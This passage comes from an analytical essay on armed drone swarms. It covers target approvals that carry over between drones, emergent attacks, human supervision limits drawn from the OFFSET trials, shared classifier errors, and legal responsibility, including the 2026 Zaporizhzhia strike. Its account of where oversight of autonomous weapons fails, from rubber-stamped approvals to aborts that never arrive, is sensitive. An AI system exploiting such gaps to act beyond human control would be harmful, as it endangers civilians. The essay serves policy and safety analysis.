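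The situation can also change while a slow missile is in flight, but the gunner can allow for the flight time before firing. With the swarm, the delay comes from something that happened to another drone, which the operator may not have noticed. The screen could show the new arrival time, if the link works and the operator has time to read it.

A larger change is to send a drone to a different target. The operator's approval still covers this if the operator examined and approved both targets. If the operator approved only the old one, the software has selected a new target, and the attack is autonomous despite the earlier approval. One change can also lead to others, as in the auction example, where the loss of A moved B to another task. If ten drones each have an approved target and one crashes, a full reallocation could change the targets of all nine remaining drones.

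A designer could make each approval lapse when the drone, the target or the arrival time changes. The swarm would then act only on the operator's specific decisions. But it would lose much of its robustness, because a single crash could require nine new approvals, and none of them could reach a drone that had lost its link. Verbruggen says one of the three main benefits of swarms is that other units can take over when one fails, so an army that wants this benefit has a reason to let approvals carry over.

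### Group behaviour that no single drone contains

Classifying a system's functions works best when someone can identify the part that performs each one. In a swarm, the rules on each drone may look harmless but produce harmful behavior in combination.

Suppose four drones view the same object from different angles and score it 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Each drone attacks only if its score is at least 0.8, but it adds 0.1 for every other drone already heading for the object, because a neighbour may have had a better view. The first drone reaches 0.8 by itself and heads for the object. The second then has 0.7 plus 0.1 and follows. The third has 0.6 plus 0.2, and the fourth 0.5 plus 0.3, so all four attack.

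Acting separately, only one of the drones would have attacked. If the first drone's score had been 0.79, none would have. One drone attacks the object despite scoring it at 0.5, although no drone has a rule to attack at that score. The operator sees four drones converging on the object, which looks like agreement among four observers, but three of them are partly copying the others. This effect makes the swarm more dangerous as a weapon and less reliable as a source of advice.

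A programmer who noticed this problem could fix it by not counting a neighbour's movement as evidence. Such problems are harder to notice when the rules are more complicated and there are more drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how the rules for individual units relate to the behaviour of the group. They say that interaction between machines may mean a loss of human control in some circumstances, but not inevitably.

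The ICRC is more pessimistic. It says complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, so people can predict their performance only as a range of probabilities tied to expected conditions. It doubts that a commander could then reasonably anticipate the effects of an attack, and concludes that weapons of this kind based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

Probabilities alone don't seem enough to support that conclusion. An artillery officer also relies on a probability distribution, for how far shells land from the aim point, but testers have measured it. The ICRC's concern is more convincing when testers haven't measured a swarm's distribution of outcomes under the conditions of its use, or can't because it changes with the number of surviving drones and the quality of their links. The problem can arise without machine learning. The four drones in the example only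 added up numbers, and the result still depended on a difference of 0.01 in one score.

A reviewer who examined any of these drones on its own would find that it attacks at 0.8. The reviewer would have to fly them together, with some drones missing and some links cut, to learn that one of them can attack at 0.5.

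## Human oversight of a swarm

A reviewer can fly a swarm many times before approving it, but the person who supervises it in combat sees a single flight and may have only seconds to decide whether an attack should go ahead. Nobody steers the drones individually, and they may change their plan before the supervisor has finished reading it. This makes it harder to define human control of a swarm and to say how much of it one person can exercise.

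### Two accounts of meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the standard that people must understand the use of force and be able to direct and limit it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) say the phrase's "constructive ambiguity" helped states discuss the issue without first agreeing on what autonomy is. Engineers, however, need a more precise standard.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. For example, if a commander relies on a system to report whether children are at a target, it must report them when they are there and not when they aren't. It must do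 so in a wide range of circumstances, because one correct report could be luck.

The second condition is *tracing*. Designers must make it possible to trace the outcome to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understood what it could do and accepted being held accountable for it. That person doesn't need to be in control at the last moment. For example, a drunk driver can't control the car properly, but the crash can still be traced to the decision to drink.

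If a swarm auctions its targets by flight time alone, a commander's reason to avoid a crowded street has no effect on the bids, and the swarm fails the tracking condition. A designer could add a cost for people nearby, or an operator who sees the street could withdraw the task. Either would help, because the condition applies to the drones, the software and the people together. The tracing condition is harder to satisfy for a group like the four drones that followed one another into an attack, because it is possible that nobody understood what they would do together.

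The two conditions do not yet amount to a design specification. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the framework and make it easier to apply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and that a system under meaningful human control can still serve a bad purpose.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), argues that the person who uses a weapon must be reasonably certain of its effects in the place of use and must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. It stresses that human involvement at earlier stages can't replace control at the point of use.

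Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to follow the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of the operator's, so a swarm that refused an order to attack a hospital could still be under meaningful human control. They could also accept building much of the control in before launch. Boulanin and colleagues, however, would not consider even a well-designed swarm sufficiently controlled if its user couldn't foresee its effects. Their standard seems safer for swarms, because a designer can't know in advance how many drones will survive a particular mission or how well their links will work.

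### Limits on target, area, time and supervision

Boulanin and colleagues sort the practical measures into three groups: limits on the weapon, control of the surroundings, and supervision. They expect most situations to require all three. Some of the limits need restating for a swarm:

- **Target type.** Every drone needs the same version of the target profile. A drone that missed an update could still attack something the commander had removed from the list.
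- **Area and time.** Twenty-five drones that search for 20 minutes do 500 drone-minutes of searching, which would take a single drone more than eight hours. If the chance of a wrong match grows with the time spent searching, a time limit that is strict for one weapon may be loose for a swarm.
- **Effects.** The user should know how many munitions of what type the weapon can deliver. If a swarm may make three strikes and jamming splits it in two, each half may make three, unless someone divided the allowance before launch.
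- **Surroundings.** An exclusion zone can keep civilian ships away from an automatic weapon at sea. Barriers and warnings do the same on land, but they are much less reliable in a town.
- **Supervision.** Jamming can end it, so the other limits must be strict enough to work without a supervisor.

### How many drones one person can manage

Researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can manage. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to instruct it:

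fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and needs 15 seconds of instruction, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. After instructing the first drone, the operator can instruct four others before the first needs attention again. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for supervising drone fleets, describes fan-out in terms of activity time and interaction time. If activity time means the whole 75-second cycle, dividing it by the 15-second interaction time also gives five.

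Five drones is an upper limit, and the number falls to four if the operator needs another five seconds to work out what each drone is doing. *FleetScape* explains that operators need this extra time because many interfaces spread the information over separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps, which they have to combine mentally. The formula also assumes that drones need help one at a time, but a jammer or a gust of wind may disrupt all of them at once.

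An operator can exceed this limit by commanding the swarm's drones in groups. If each instruction covers 20 drones, an operator with a fan-out of five can direct 100. But grouping doesn't reduce the work of approving targets, because each target needs its own check.

Suppose a swarm proposes 30 targets in two minutes. One operator would have four seconds for each, compared with the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on each name from Lavender. If a proper check takes a minute, one operator could check only two targets in that time, and checking all 30 would take 15 operators. With four seconds per target, an operator could do little more than rubber-stamp the swarm's choices. Boulanin and colleagues say this could make the swarm an autonomous weapon system "masquerading" as a remote-controlled weapon.

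They also cite a staffing formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who recommend one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. For 25 drones with one payload each, that makes 51 people. No army would buy a swarm that needed so many, and the formula probably overstates what is needed when the drones fly themselves. But the reasoning behind it still applies to a swarm, because one person can't properly watch the targets, the surroundings and the condition of the machines at the same time.

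### The OFFSET trials

The main field evidence on how many robots one person can supervise comes from OFFSET, DARPA's programme on swarms for infantry units. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last of six field experiments, at a military training town in Fort Campbell, Tennessee. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker, who belonged to the team that built the swarm, measured the workload of the people in command and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

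Two participants mostly took turns commanding the swarm. Each wore a virtual-reality headset in a building, out of sight of the robots. The swarm included up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles, and its missions were to search the town, deal with mock enemies and secure a high-value target. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, the commanders selected a "play", as a quarterback does, and could make small adjustments to it. Software then chose suitable robots nearby.

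The researchers collected data during 12 shifts. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. It classified 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. IEEE Spectrum, reporting on the later journal version, gives the figure as 3 per cent. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, emphasises that workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows whether the commander was overloaded when a mistake would have mattered.

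One commander described feeling "red lined" when unable to rely on the software to choose the robots. In one case, the software treated real and simulated drones as interchangeable, although launching a real one by mistake could have injured the safety crew standing near it. The commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand. This was also a failure of tracking, because the software didn't respond to a fact that mattered a great deal to the people involved. Of the situations the commanders described, this one came closest to a decision about someone's safety, and group commands didn't help with it.

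In another case, the position data lagged by at least half a minute. The commander knew the display was wrong but kept assigning tasks, and later called this "flying blind".

#### How far the results carry over

The trials are good evidence that one person can assign tasks to more than 100 robots in real streets, despite bad weather and an unreliable network, but much weaker evidence that one person can supervise attacks.

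- **Recognition was easy.** Printed tags stood in for civilians, enemies and explosives. The robots read a tag and looked up what it represented. Adams and colleagues say that a system with more recognition errors, or one that displayed its confidence, might increase the commander's workload.
- **The participants were experts.** Both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. They used the interface for three to eight hours a week.
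- **They had help.** Other team members swapped batteries, watched for accidents and told the commander which plans and tactics to issue.
- **Part of the workload was an assumption.** The headset couldn't track the commanders' eyes, so the researchers took visual workload from an existing model of a person supervising one aircraft. Seeing was probably the largest part of the job.
- **Nobody tested judgement.** The researchers measured workload and reported that the commanders completed their missions. They did not plant false targets to see whether a commander would reject them.

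Supervision can also involve very little control. *GURU* mentions trials in CODE, another DARPA programme, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, sometimes with communications offline. While the link was down, the commander's control was limited to the instructions the aircraft had already received.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) tests only one part of the supervisor's job, keeping track of many moving objects. Viewers watch a seven-second clip of a simulated flock in which one drone disappears, then name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. There are four colours, so a guess is right a quarter of the time. The experiment assumes that both answers depend partly on the size of the flock in the previous clip. This is relevant to combat, where a swarm may shrink suddenly. But software could often report a missing drone, as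 the paper acknowledges, and the experiment does not test how well people judge doubtful targets, which is the part of the job they are supposed to keep.

### Independent errors and shared errors

Suppose 25 drones each examine a different civilian vehicle, and each has a 2 per cent chance of labelling it as military. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false identification is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40 per cent. If all the drones use the same model and meet the same misleading conditions, they may instead all be right or all be wrong. The table compares the two extremes.

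| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one drone is wrong | 40% | 2% |
| Expected number of wrong drones | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average number wrong, when any are | 1.3 | 25 |
| Chance of finding an error by checking five vehicles, when there is one | About 25% | 100% |

The last row assumes that the check is reliable. With independent errors, the supervisor usually has to check nearly all the labels to find one wrong one among 24 correct ones. Having a second drone examine the same vehicle helps a good deal. With three drones and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong label falls from 2 per cent to about 0.12 per cent.

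If the drones' errors are fully shared, the majority is wrong as often as a single drone, and 25 matching labels give false reassurance. One careful check is enough to expose the problem if the operator uses information from outside the shared model. An operator with two minutes might therefore do better to spend one of them checking a single vehicle than to give every vehicle a few seconds. That would be the wrong choice if the errors were independent, and the operator may not know which kind of error to expect.

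Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a shared error can remain hidden. A classifier that seemed very good at distinguishing photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies was actually detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, if the images used to train a swarm showed most missile launchers on snow, the drones could work well all summer and then mistake every lorry for a launcher when it first snowed.

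Real swarms probably fall between the two extremes. If each drone has a 1 per cent chance of making an independent error and there is a 1 per cent chance of an error shared by all the drones, each drone is still wrong about 2 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one drone is wrong is then about 23 per cent. Designers can make shared errors less likely by giving the drones different sensors or differently trained models. This makes the swarm harder to maintain and test, and models trained on the same images may still make the same mistakes.

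### What the operator must be able to see and contest

An operator can look for shared errors only if the display shows where each label came from. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, examines human-swarm teaming in disaster response, as part of a Dutch project that develops swarms for both soldiers and rescuers. He recommends that interfaces show:

- how uncertain each identification is, and where sensors disagree
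- which values the system measured and which it inferred or predicted
- when and why the swarm changes its level of autonomy

Longo's medical example shows how a simple category can hide unreliable measurements. In one study he cites, drones estimated people's heart rates with an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute and failed in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the results. A rescuer who sees only "urgent" or "not urgent" cannot tell a good reading from a bad one. The operator of the armed swarm over the farmland has the same difficulty if the screen shows only the merged score of 0.90, not the two separate scores of 0.7 and 0.8.

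Operators must also be able to challenge what they see. Longo asks whether they can contest, override or stop a change of autonomy or a task assignment at any time. In a swarm, rejecting one attack may not be enough. If the operator stops drone B from attacking a harvester but it remains listed as a launcher, the auction may assign the attack to drone C. The rejection has to remove the launcher label for every drone, including any that were out of contact when the operator rejected the attack.

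Showing operators more information also gives them more to read, and nobody can study two scores, a sensor conflict and a list of inferred values in four seconds. Longo recommends brief reasons during the operation and fuller ones afterwards. He also discusses systems that estimate an operator's workload from signals such as heart rate or brain activity, and hand tasks to the machine when the operator seems overloaded. In a rescue, the swarm might then plan its own search for a while. If an armed swarm took over target approval in the same way, it would become an AWS just when the most proposals were arriving. A designer could exempt approvals from the handover, but the operator would still have too many to handle.

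Longo calls his design proposals working hypotheses. They come from a narrative review that concentrates on civil uses, so they are worth testing on military operators but are not yet evidence that those operators would catch more errors.

### What each safeguard leaves uncovered

| Safeguard | What it can do | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | Lets a person compare a label with an image | Errors that the operator has no time or independent information to notice |
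| Approval of a group | Reduces the number of decisions | A wrong object in the group, or one that joins it later |
| Limits on area and time | Restrict the swarm even without a link | Civilians and misidentified objects inside the limits |
| Abort command | Stops an attack after approval | Drones out of contact, and errors that nobody notices in time |
| Default behaviour after link loss | Works without a supervisor | Errors made while the link is working |
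| Logging | Helps investigators reconstruct an attack | The attack itself, and records lost with a drone |
| Testing the whole swarm | Can reveal group behaviour before use | Conditions and combinations that nobody tried |

Group approval does not by itself give the operator more time to examine each target. If the operator has two minutes to review 30 targets sorted into five groups, that allows 24 seconds per group, which is still four seconds per target. Grouping helps when the objects belong together, as vehicles in one military column do, because evidence about one is then also evidence about the others. Another option is to limit the swarm to as many proposals as its operator can examine. The swarm would then miss some targets, and automation bias could still affect the remaining approvals.

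An abort command has to arrive in time. The OFFSET display fell half a minute behind, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in that time, so a drone that appears to be 800 metres from its target may already have hit it. The command must also reach every drone. If each of 25 drones has an independent 95 per cent chance of receiving it, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one does not. Drones can relay the command to one another, which helps unless a hill blocks the signal to a whole group.

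The order "stop" also needs a definition. Boulanin and colleagues mention deactivation functions that make a weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a set area. These functions can also trigger automatically if the weapon malfunctions or goes beyond its limits. A drone that destroys itself is probably harmless over a field but may cause harm over a street.

Designers could replace the abort command with a rule that a drone may attack only while it keeps receiving permission. Losing the signal would then prevent an attack, but an enemy could protect a target by jamming. A compromise is to let a drone that loses the signal finish an attack that a person has already approved, within a short time limit, and otherwise return. This still wouldn't protect someone who walks up to the target after the link has failed.

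Longo notes that many logs would show that an operator approved a category, but not how uncertain that category was or what the operator could have known. He wants logs to include the reasons available at the time. In a swarm of one-way attack drones, each drone destroys its own memory when it strikes, so it would have to send its records to another drone first. The jamming that makes an attack hard to supervise may also prevent that.

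Testing the whole swarm is the only safeguard in the table that could have revealed the drone that attacked at a score of 0.5. But testers can try only a small sample of the possible swarms. If any of 25 drones may be missing, there are more than 33 million combinations, even before testers vary the weather or the radio links.

Shared errors also reduce the evidence each test flight provides. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone's error rate is below 2 per cent, testers need about 149 trials without an error. If the drones' errors are independent, six flights of 25 drones are enough. If all the drones fail together, each flight counts as one trial, and testers need 149 flights in conditions as varied as those of the war. They might have to repeat the tests after an update to the shared model.

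## Who is responsible when something goes wrong

However well an army tests its weapons, some strikes will kill the wrong people. The question of who is responsible can then mean several things. A bereaved family may want someone to blame, a prosecutor needs a suspect, and a court that awards damages needs someone who can pay. The table sets out five forms of responsibility, each with its own condition, so a strike may meet one condition without meeting the others.

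| Form | Who answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | A person | Control over the act, and knowledge of the facts that matter |
| Individual criminal liability | A person | Intent, or for some crimes recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed crimes or were about to, and the superior knew or should have known but did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them |
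| State responsibility | A state | The act is the state's own, as the acts of its armed forces are, and it breaks an international obligation |
| Maker's liability | A manufacturer or programmer | A defect or carelessness caused the harm |

Helping to cause a death is not enough for a criminal conviction. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causation, a matter of fact, from attribution, a judgement about who ought to bear legal responsibility. War crimes must be "willful", which according to Crootof's *War torts* (2016) means that the accused intended the violation or acted recklessly, depending on the crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reads international criminal law more strictly, as requiring intent tied to a specific attack.

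Command responsibility is a poor fit for autonomous weapons because it holds superiors responsible for other people's crimes. A drone can't commit a crime, so if no soldier committed one either, there was no crime for the superior to prevent. A commander who keeps launching a drone model known to hit civilians may still be guilty of a crime of their own.

### The responsibility-gap argument

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame. Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals describe what they will do and so transfer control from the manufacturer to the operator. If a candle works normally and burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

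A machine that learns while in use doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground, records how easy each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator gave no such command, and the programmer wrote a suitable algorithm without mistakes. The vehicle's decision depended on records that it made after landing. Some learning machines even have to make errors in order to improve, so nobody can remove the errors beforehand. His argument has three steps:

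1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could sufficiently control and foresee.
2. What a learning machine does depends partly on its experience in use, which neither its maker nor its operator can control or foresee.
3. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no targeting error and has reasons for what it does, such as avoiding the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

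- **The programmer** may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong people. Even without a warning, the more autonomous the machine is, the less its programmer could predict or control its choices. Blaming the programmer would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- **The commanding officer** accepted a risk by launching the machine. But if it really chooses its own targets, the officer would be taking the blame for decisions that someone in that position could not control.
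- **The machine** can't suffer, so nothing that people did to it would count as punishment.

He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to bear the blame. Because he thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

This conclusion doesn't apply to most weapons in use now. Sparrow compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, and says that when a machine has little autonomy, any responsibility lies with the person who put it in place. Engineers can also train a drone's software before launch and then freeze it, so it learns nothing in flight. This weakens step 2 but doesn't remove it, because nobody can read a neural network's rules the way a programmer reads code, and Matthias counts this as a loss of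 control too.

Step 1 leaves open how much a person has to foresee. Matthias says that statistics don't help, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly doesn't rule out an error by one of them. But people are often responsible for a risk even when they can't predict the outcome in detail. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even without knowing which child would run into the road.

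### Two replies

According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's summary of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) holds that whoever deploys an autonomous weapon remains responsible for the results, including for assessing precautions before launch.

Sparrow asks who chose the target, whereas Schmitt's reply concerns who chose to launch. A commander has full control over the launch, so on Schmitt's account the commander is to blame if launching was wrong given what they knew or should have found out. That still leaves nobody to blame when the launch was reasonable and the weapon then did something terrible. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. His objection therefore depends largely on how often a reasonable launch ends in a strike that looks unlawful, and there are no public data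 on this.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that when jamming cuts off contact with a drone, nobody can verify what it saw or attacked, even afterwards. This makes a case harder to prove, but it may also make the launch harder to justify, since the commander knew that nobody could stop the drone or learn from its mistakes.

The other reply is that states remain liable whatever any individual intended. Victims of a drone that belongs to a state's armed forces don't need to find out which officer or programmer was at fault, but they do need to show that the state broke a rule. Crootof (2022) points out in *War Torts* that no one is liable for harm that was lawful but unintended, however many civilians it affects. Victims can therefore hold a state responsible for a careless launch, but not if its forces took care and the drone harmed them anyway.

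Payment by a state also does less for victims who want to see a guilty party condemned. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that punishing individuals gives victims that satisfaction and deters future crimes. It adds that assigning guilt to individuals helps to avoid collective blame, which a payment by a state might encourage.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided that drone.

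Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, lists the evidence. The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. The drone that killed the three flew in a group of about six drones, none of which emitted radio signals. The computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its terrain images and its code, which they said showed the kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

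The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. They don't show that it selected a target, because a drone following a stored route doesn't need an antenna either. The evidence of selection is the code, and the public knows about it only from Ukrainian experts and officials, whose country is at war with Russia. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

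Accounts differ on what the operators chose:

| Account | What people chose | What the software chose |
|---|---|---|
| Meduza | A specific target, such as a petrol station | The final target, such as propane tanks |
| The Insider | A specific petrol station | A target, after training to recognise propane tanks |
| McAuliffe, in Salon | The station, as a target area | The final aim point |
| Castellanos-Jankiewicz | Propane tanks at a petrol station | How to steer there |
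| Glavcom | An area | The target itself |

The Insider's article is *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, and Glavcom's is *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі*. At least four of the five accounts draw on the same New York Times report, so the majority for a specific station is not independent confirmation. The differences between the accounts may come from paraphrase.

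The Insider and Glavcom both report that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. The direct cause of the deaths was therefore a flying error. The responsibility-gap argument is about choices like the software's choice of a tank, but here that choice mattered only because it determined the drone's path.

If the operators chose the station, blame doesn't depend much on the software. Under the law, a petrol station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. None of these accounts mentions a military use. Deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime, and a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended to kill these three people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim",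 but that is also true of many artillery crews.

If the operators chose only an area, it is less clear who chose this station, but someone still trained the software to attack propane tanks, and someone launched the drone into a city. Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* quotes the head of the regional administration saying that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations since the morning. This suggests that people had selected petrol stations as targets, but drones that had learned to look for propane tanks might also have attacked one station after another by themselves.

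The operators could foresee the general danger, though they probably couldn't foresee that this drone would hit that building. If trials had shown that one in ten of these drones hits an obstacle near its target, a commander launching six couldn't tell which would crash, but the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent. Launching them at a place where people stop for fuel, knowing that risk, would look reckless. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If so, Russia was testing its weapon on an inhabited city and could hardly use its own lack of test data as an excuse.

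A clear rule about human control would make fault easier to establish. According to McAuliffe, Ukrainian defence ministry rules require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an attack. Under such a rule, launching a drone that can't send targets to a person for verification is a breach, whatever the commander foresaw. Russian officials instead describe human control as the ability to alter or deactivate a system or to limit its targets. If a drone has no antenna, commanders can control it only through limits set before launch.

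Irtafax also reported that Ukrainian authorities opened a case for a violation of the laws of war involving intentional killing. They may never arrest the people who launched the drone. That would be a failure of enforcement, and it could also have happened if a pilot had steered the drone by video.

### An officer who approves a false recommendation

Suppose decision-support software lists a warehouse as a weapons store. An officer has two minutes to decide, sees a high score and a recent satellite image, and approves the strike. The warehouse has in fact held food aid for the past year, and the strike kills 11 people.

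The missile did what the officer expected. The officer chose a particular building and could have refused, so they had control, at least formally, but they didn't know what was actually in the building. Someone who honestly believes that a building holds weapons doesn't intend to attack civilians, which rules out crimes that require intent. Whether the officer was reckless depends on whether they had reason to doubt that belief, such as a warning about the age of the data.

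Sparrow described a similar problem in 2007. His example is a fighter pilot who sees other aircraft only as icons, which an AI system marks as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong. He thinks a version of the responsibility gap appears even when a person makes the final decision.

Other people also contributed to the strike on the warehouse:

- An analyst recorded the change of use, but in a separate database.
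- The developers didn't build in a warning for old records, because the army hadn't asked for one.
- A staff officer set the two-minute limit.
- A commander demanded 200 approved targets by evening.

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Each person can say, perhaps sincerely, that checking the warehouse was someone else's job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility for what it does.

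Spreading responsibility over many people doesn't necessarily create a gap. In the Mars case, nobody could have known how the vehicle's experience would affect its route, but in the warehouse case the army already had the information, and several people could have acted differently. An investigation might find that two or three of them were partly to blame. The case is harder if each person was only slightly careless, because none of them then meets the standard for a crime, although the organisation as a whole took a large risk.

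In that situation, the people who set the working conditions are often better candidates for blame than the officer. A commander who knows that a list contains errors and allows only seconds to check each name, as officers reported of Lavender, can foresee that some of the people killed will be the wrong ones, even without knowing which.

Adding another approving officer wouldn't help if that officer also had no time to check. Matthias makes a similar point about a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. He rejects the idea that an expert should verify each result and take responsibility for it, because the program would be unnecessary if an expert were available.

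### A drone reassigned after approval

In a swarm, the two problems can occur together. Consider an invented case:

1. At 14:00 an operator studies a clear image of a military truck and approves an attack on it. Drone A should arrive in two minutes.
2. At 14:01 drone A crashes. The swarm passes the task, with its approval, to drone C, which needs six minutes.
3. At 14:04 the truck drives under some trees. A minute later a baker's van comes out on the other side, and the tracking software treats it as the same vehicle.
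4. Drone C's camera gives the van a score of only 0.6 for "military truck". The swarm requires 0.85 to propose a new target, but no new score for a target that a person has already approved.
5. At 14:07 drone C hits the van and kills two people.

The usual first test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without a given factor. Here it produces too many answers.

| Change | Result | Who could have made it |
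|---|---|---|
| Drone A doesn't crash | It hits the truck at 14:02 | Possibly nobody |
| Approval lapses when another drone takes over | The operator has to look again and may notice the van | Whoever wrote or set the approval rule |
| The software reports a hidden vehicle as lost | Drone C breaks off | The tracking programmers |
| Drone C needs a score of 0.85 from its own camera | Drone C breaks off | The guidance programmers |
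| The operator watches to the end and aborts | The van survives, if the link works | The operator, or whoever set the operator's workload |

Each rule had a sensible purpose. Passing on approvals keeps the swarm working after a loss. Vehicles constantly disappear behind trees, so a tracker that dropped them each time would be useless. Not requiring a second score lets the judgement of the person who looked at the truck stand. The rules are dangerous in combination, and perhaps nobody tested them together with a crash, a delay and tree cover. It is therefore unclear whether anyone foresaw the danger, as it was in Zaporizhzhia, and responsibility is spread over many people, as it was with the warehouse.

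Investigators may also be unable to tell which rule or drone caused the strike. If the only record that survives drone C's explosion is "target 1 attacked", there are at least two explanations. A scout may have confused the van with the truck and sent drone C the wrong position, or drone C may have lost the truck and locked on to the van by itself. The first explanation implicates the tracking programmers and the second the guidance programmers. If they work for different companies, each has a motive to blame the other.

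The operator is a poor candidate for blame. The operator approved a strike on a truck when the strike was two minutes away. An operator who knew that approvals could pass to other drones accepted some risk, but one who didn't know approved something quite different from what happened. A better candidate is whoever accepted the swarm for service without finding out how long an approval could last and what might change in the meantime. That person may have been careless without being reckless, and carelessness usually isn't enough for a war crime.

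State responsibility is much easier to establish here. Drones A and C belonged to the same army, so the victims' families wouldn't have to prove which one made the mistake. They would have a claim only if they could show that the army failed to take feasible precautions, for example by leaving an approval in force after the swarm lost sight of the truck.

### Remedies

**Mission logs** help investigators prove what happened. For the van, they would need the image that the operator approved, each reassignment, each moment when the tracker lost or regained a vehicle, and the software version on each drone. The computer in Zaporizhzhia served as an accidental log because experts could read its terrain images and target classes, but those data have not been enough to publicly establish what the operators chose. Armies will usually encrypt their logs, and the army that holds them may be the one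 under investigation. Logs therefore help victims only if an outsider can demand access. Even a complete log can show that nobody was at fault, in which case the gap in responsibility remains.

**A named commander** would ensure that someone is always answerable. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for a machine's actions in advance. This answers part of Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because the officer has agreed to be held responsible.

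But agreeing to answer for an act doesn't make a person guilty of it. A commander can promise to explain a strike, resign over it or accept a penalty under military rules. A criminal court still needs evidence of intent or recklessness, and Crootof holds that without either, nobody should be criminally liable. The proposal may help most before launch, because a general who has to sign for the swarm has a strong reason to ask how long its approvals last. If the army names a junior officer instead, that officer will take the blame for a design they can't change.

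**Recklessness standards** fit autonomous weapons better than a test of intent, because a commander can know the size of a risk without knowing who will die. They would cover the commander who launched six drones with a 47 per cent chance of a crash. They work less well if nobody measured the risk, and could encourage armies not to measure it. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring tests before use and punishing commanders who launch without them. Recklessness standards would do little in the warehouse case, where many people each took a small risk.

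**No-fault compensation** would not require proof that anyone did wrong. Crootof expects autonomous weapons to do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship or shooting down an airliner, without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She argues that criminal law is about guilt, whereas tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, developed to deal with unintended harm. She suggests that autonomous weapons might lead states to recognise international "war torts", much as the Industrial Revolution fostered modern tort law.

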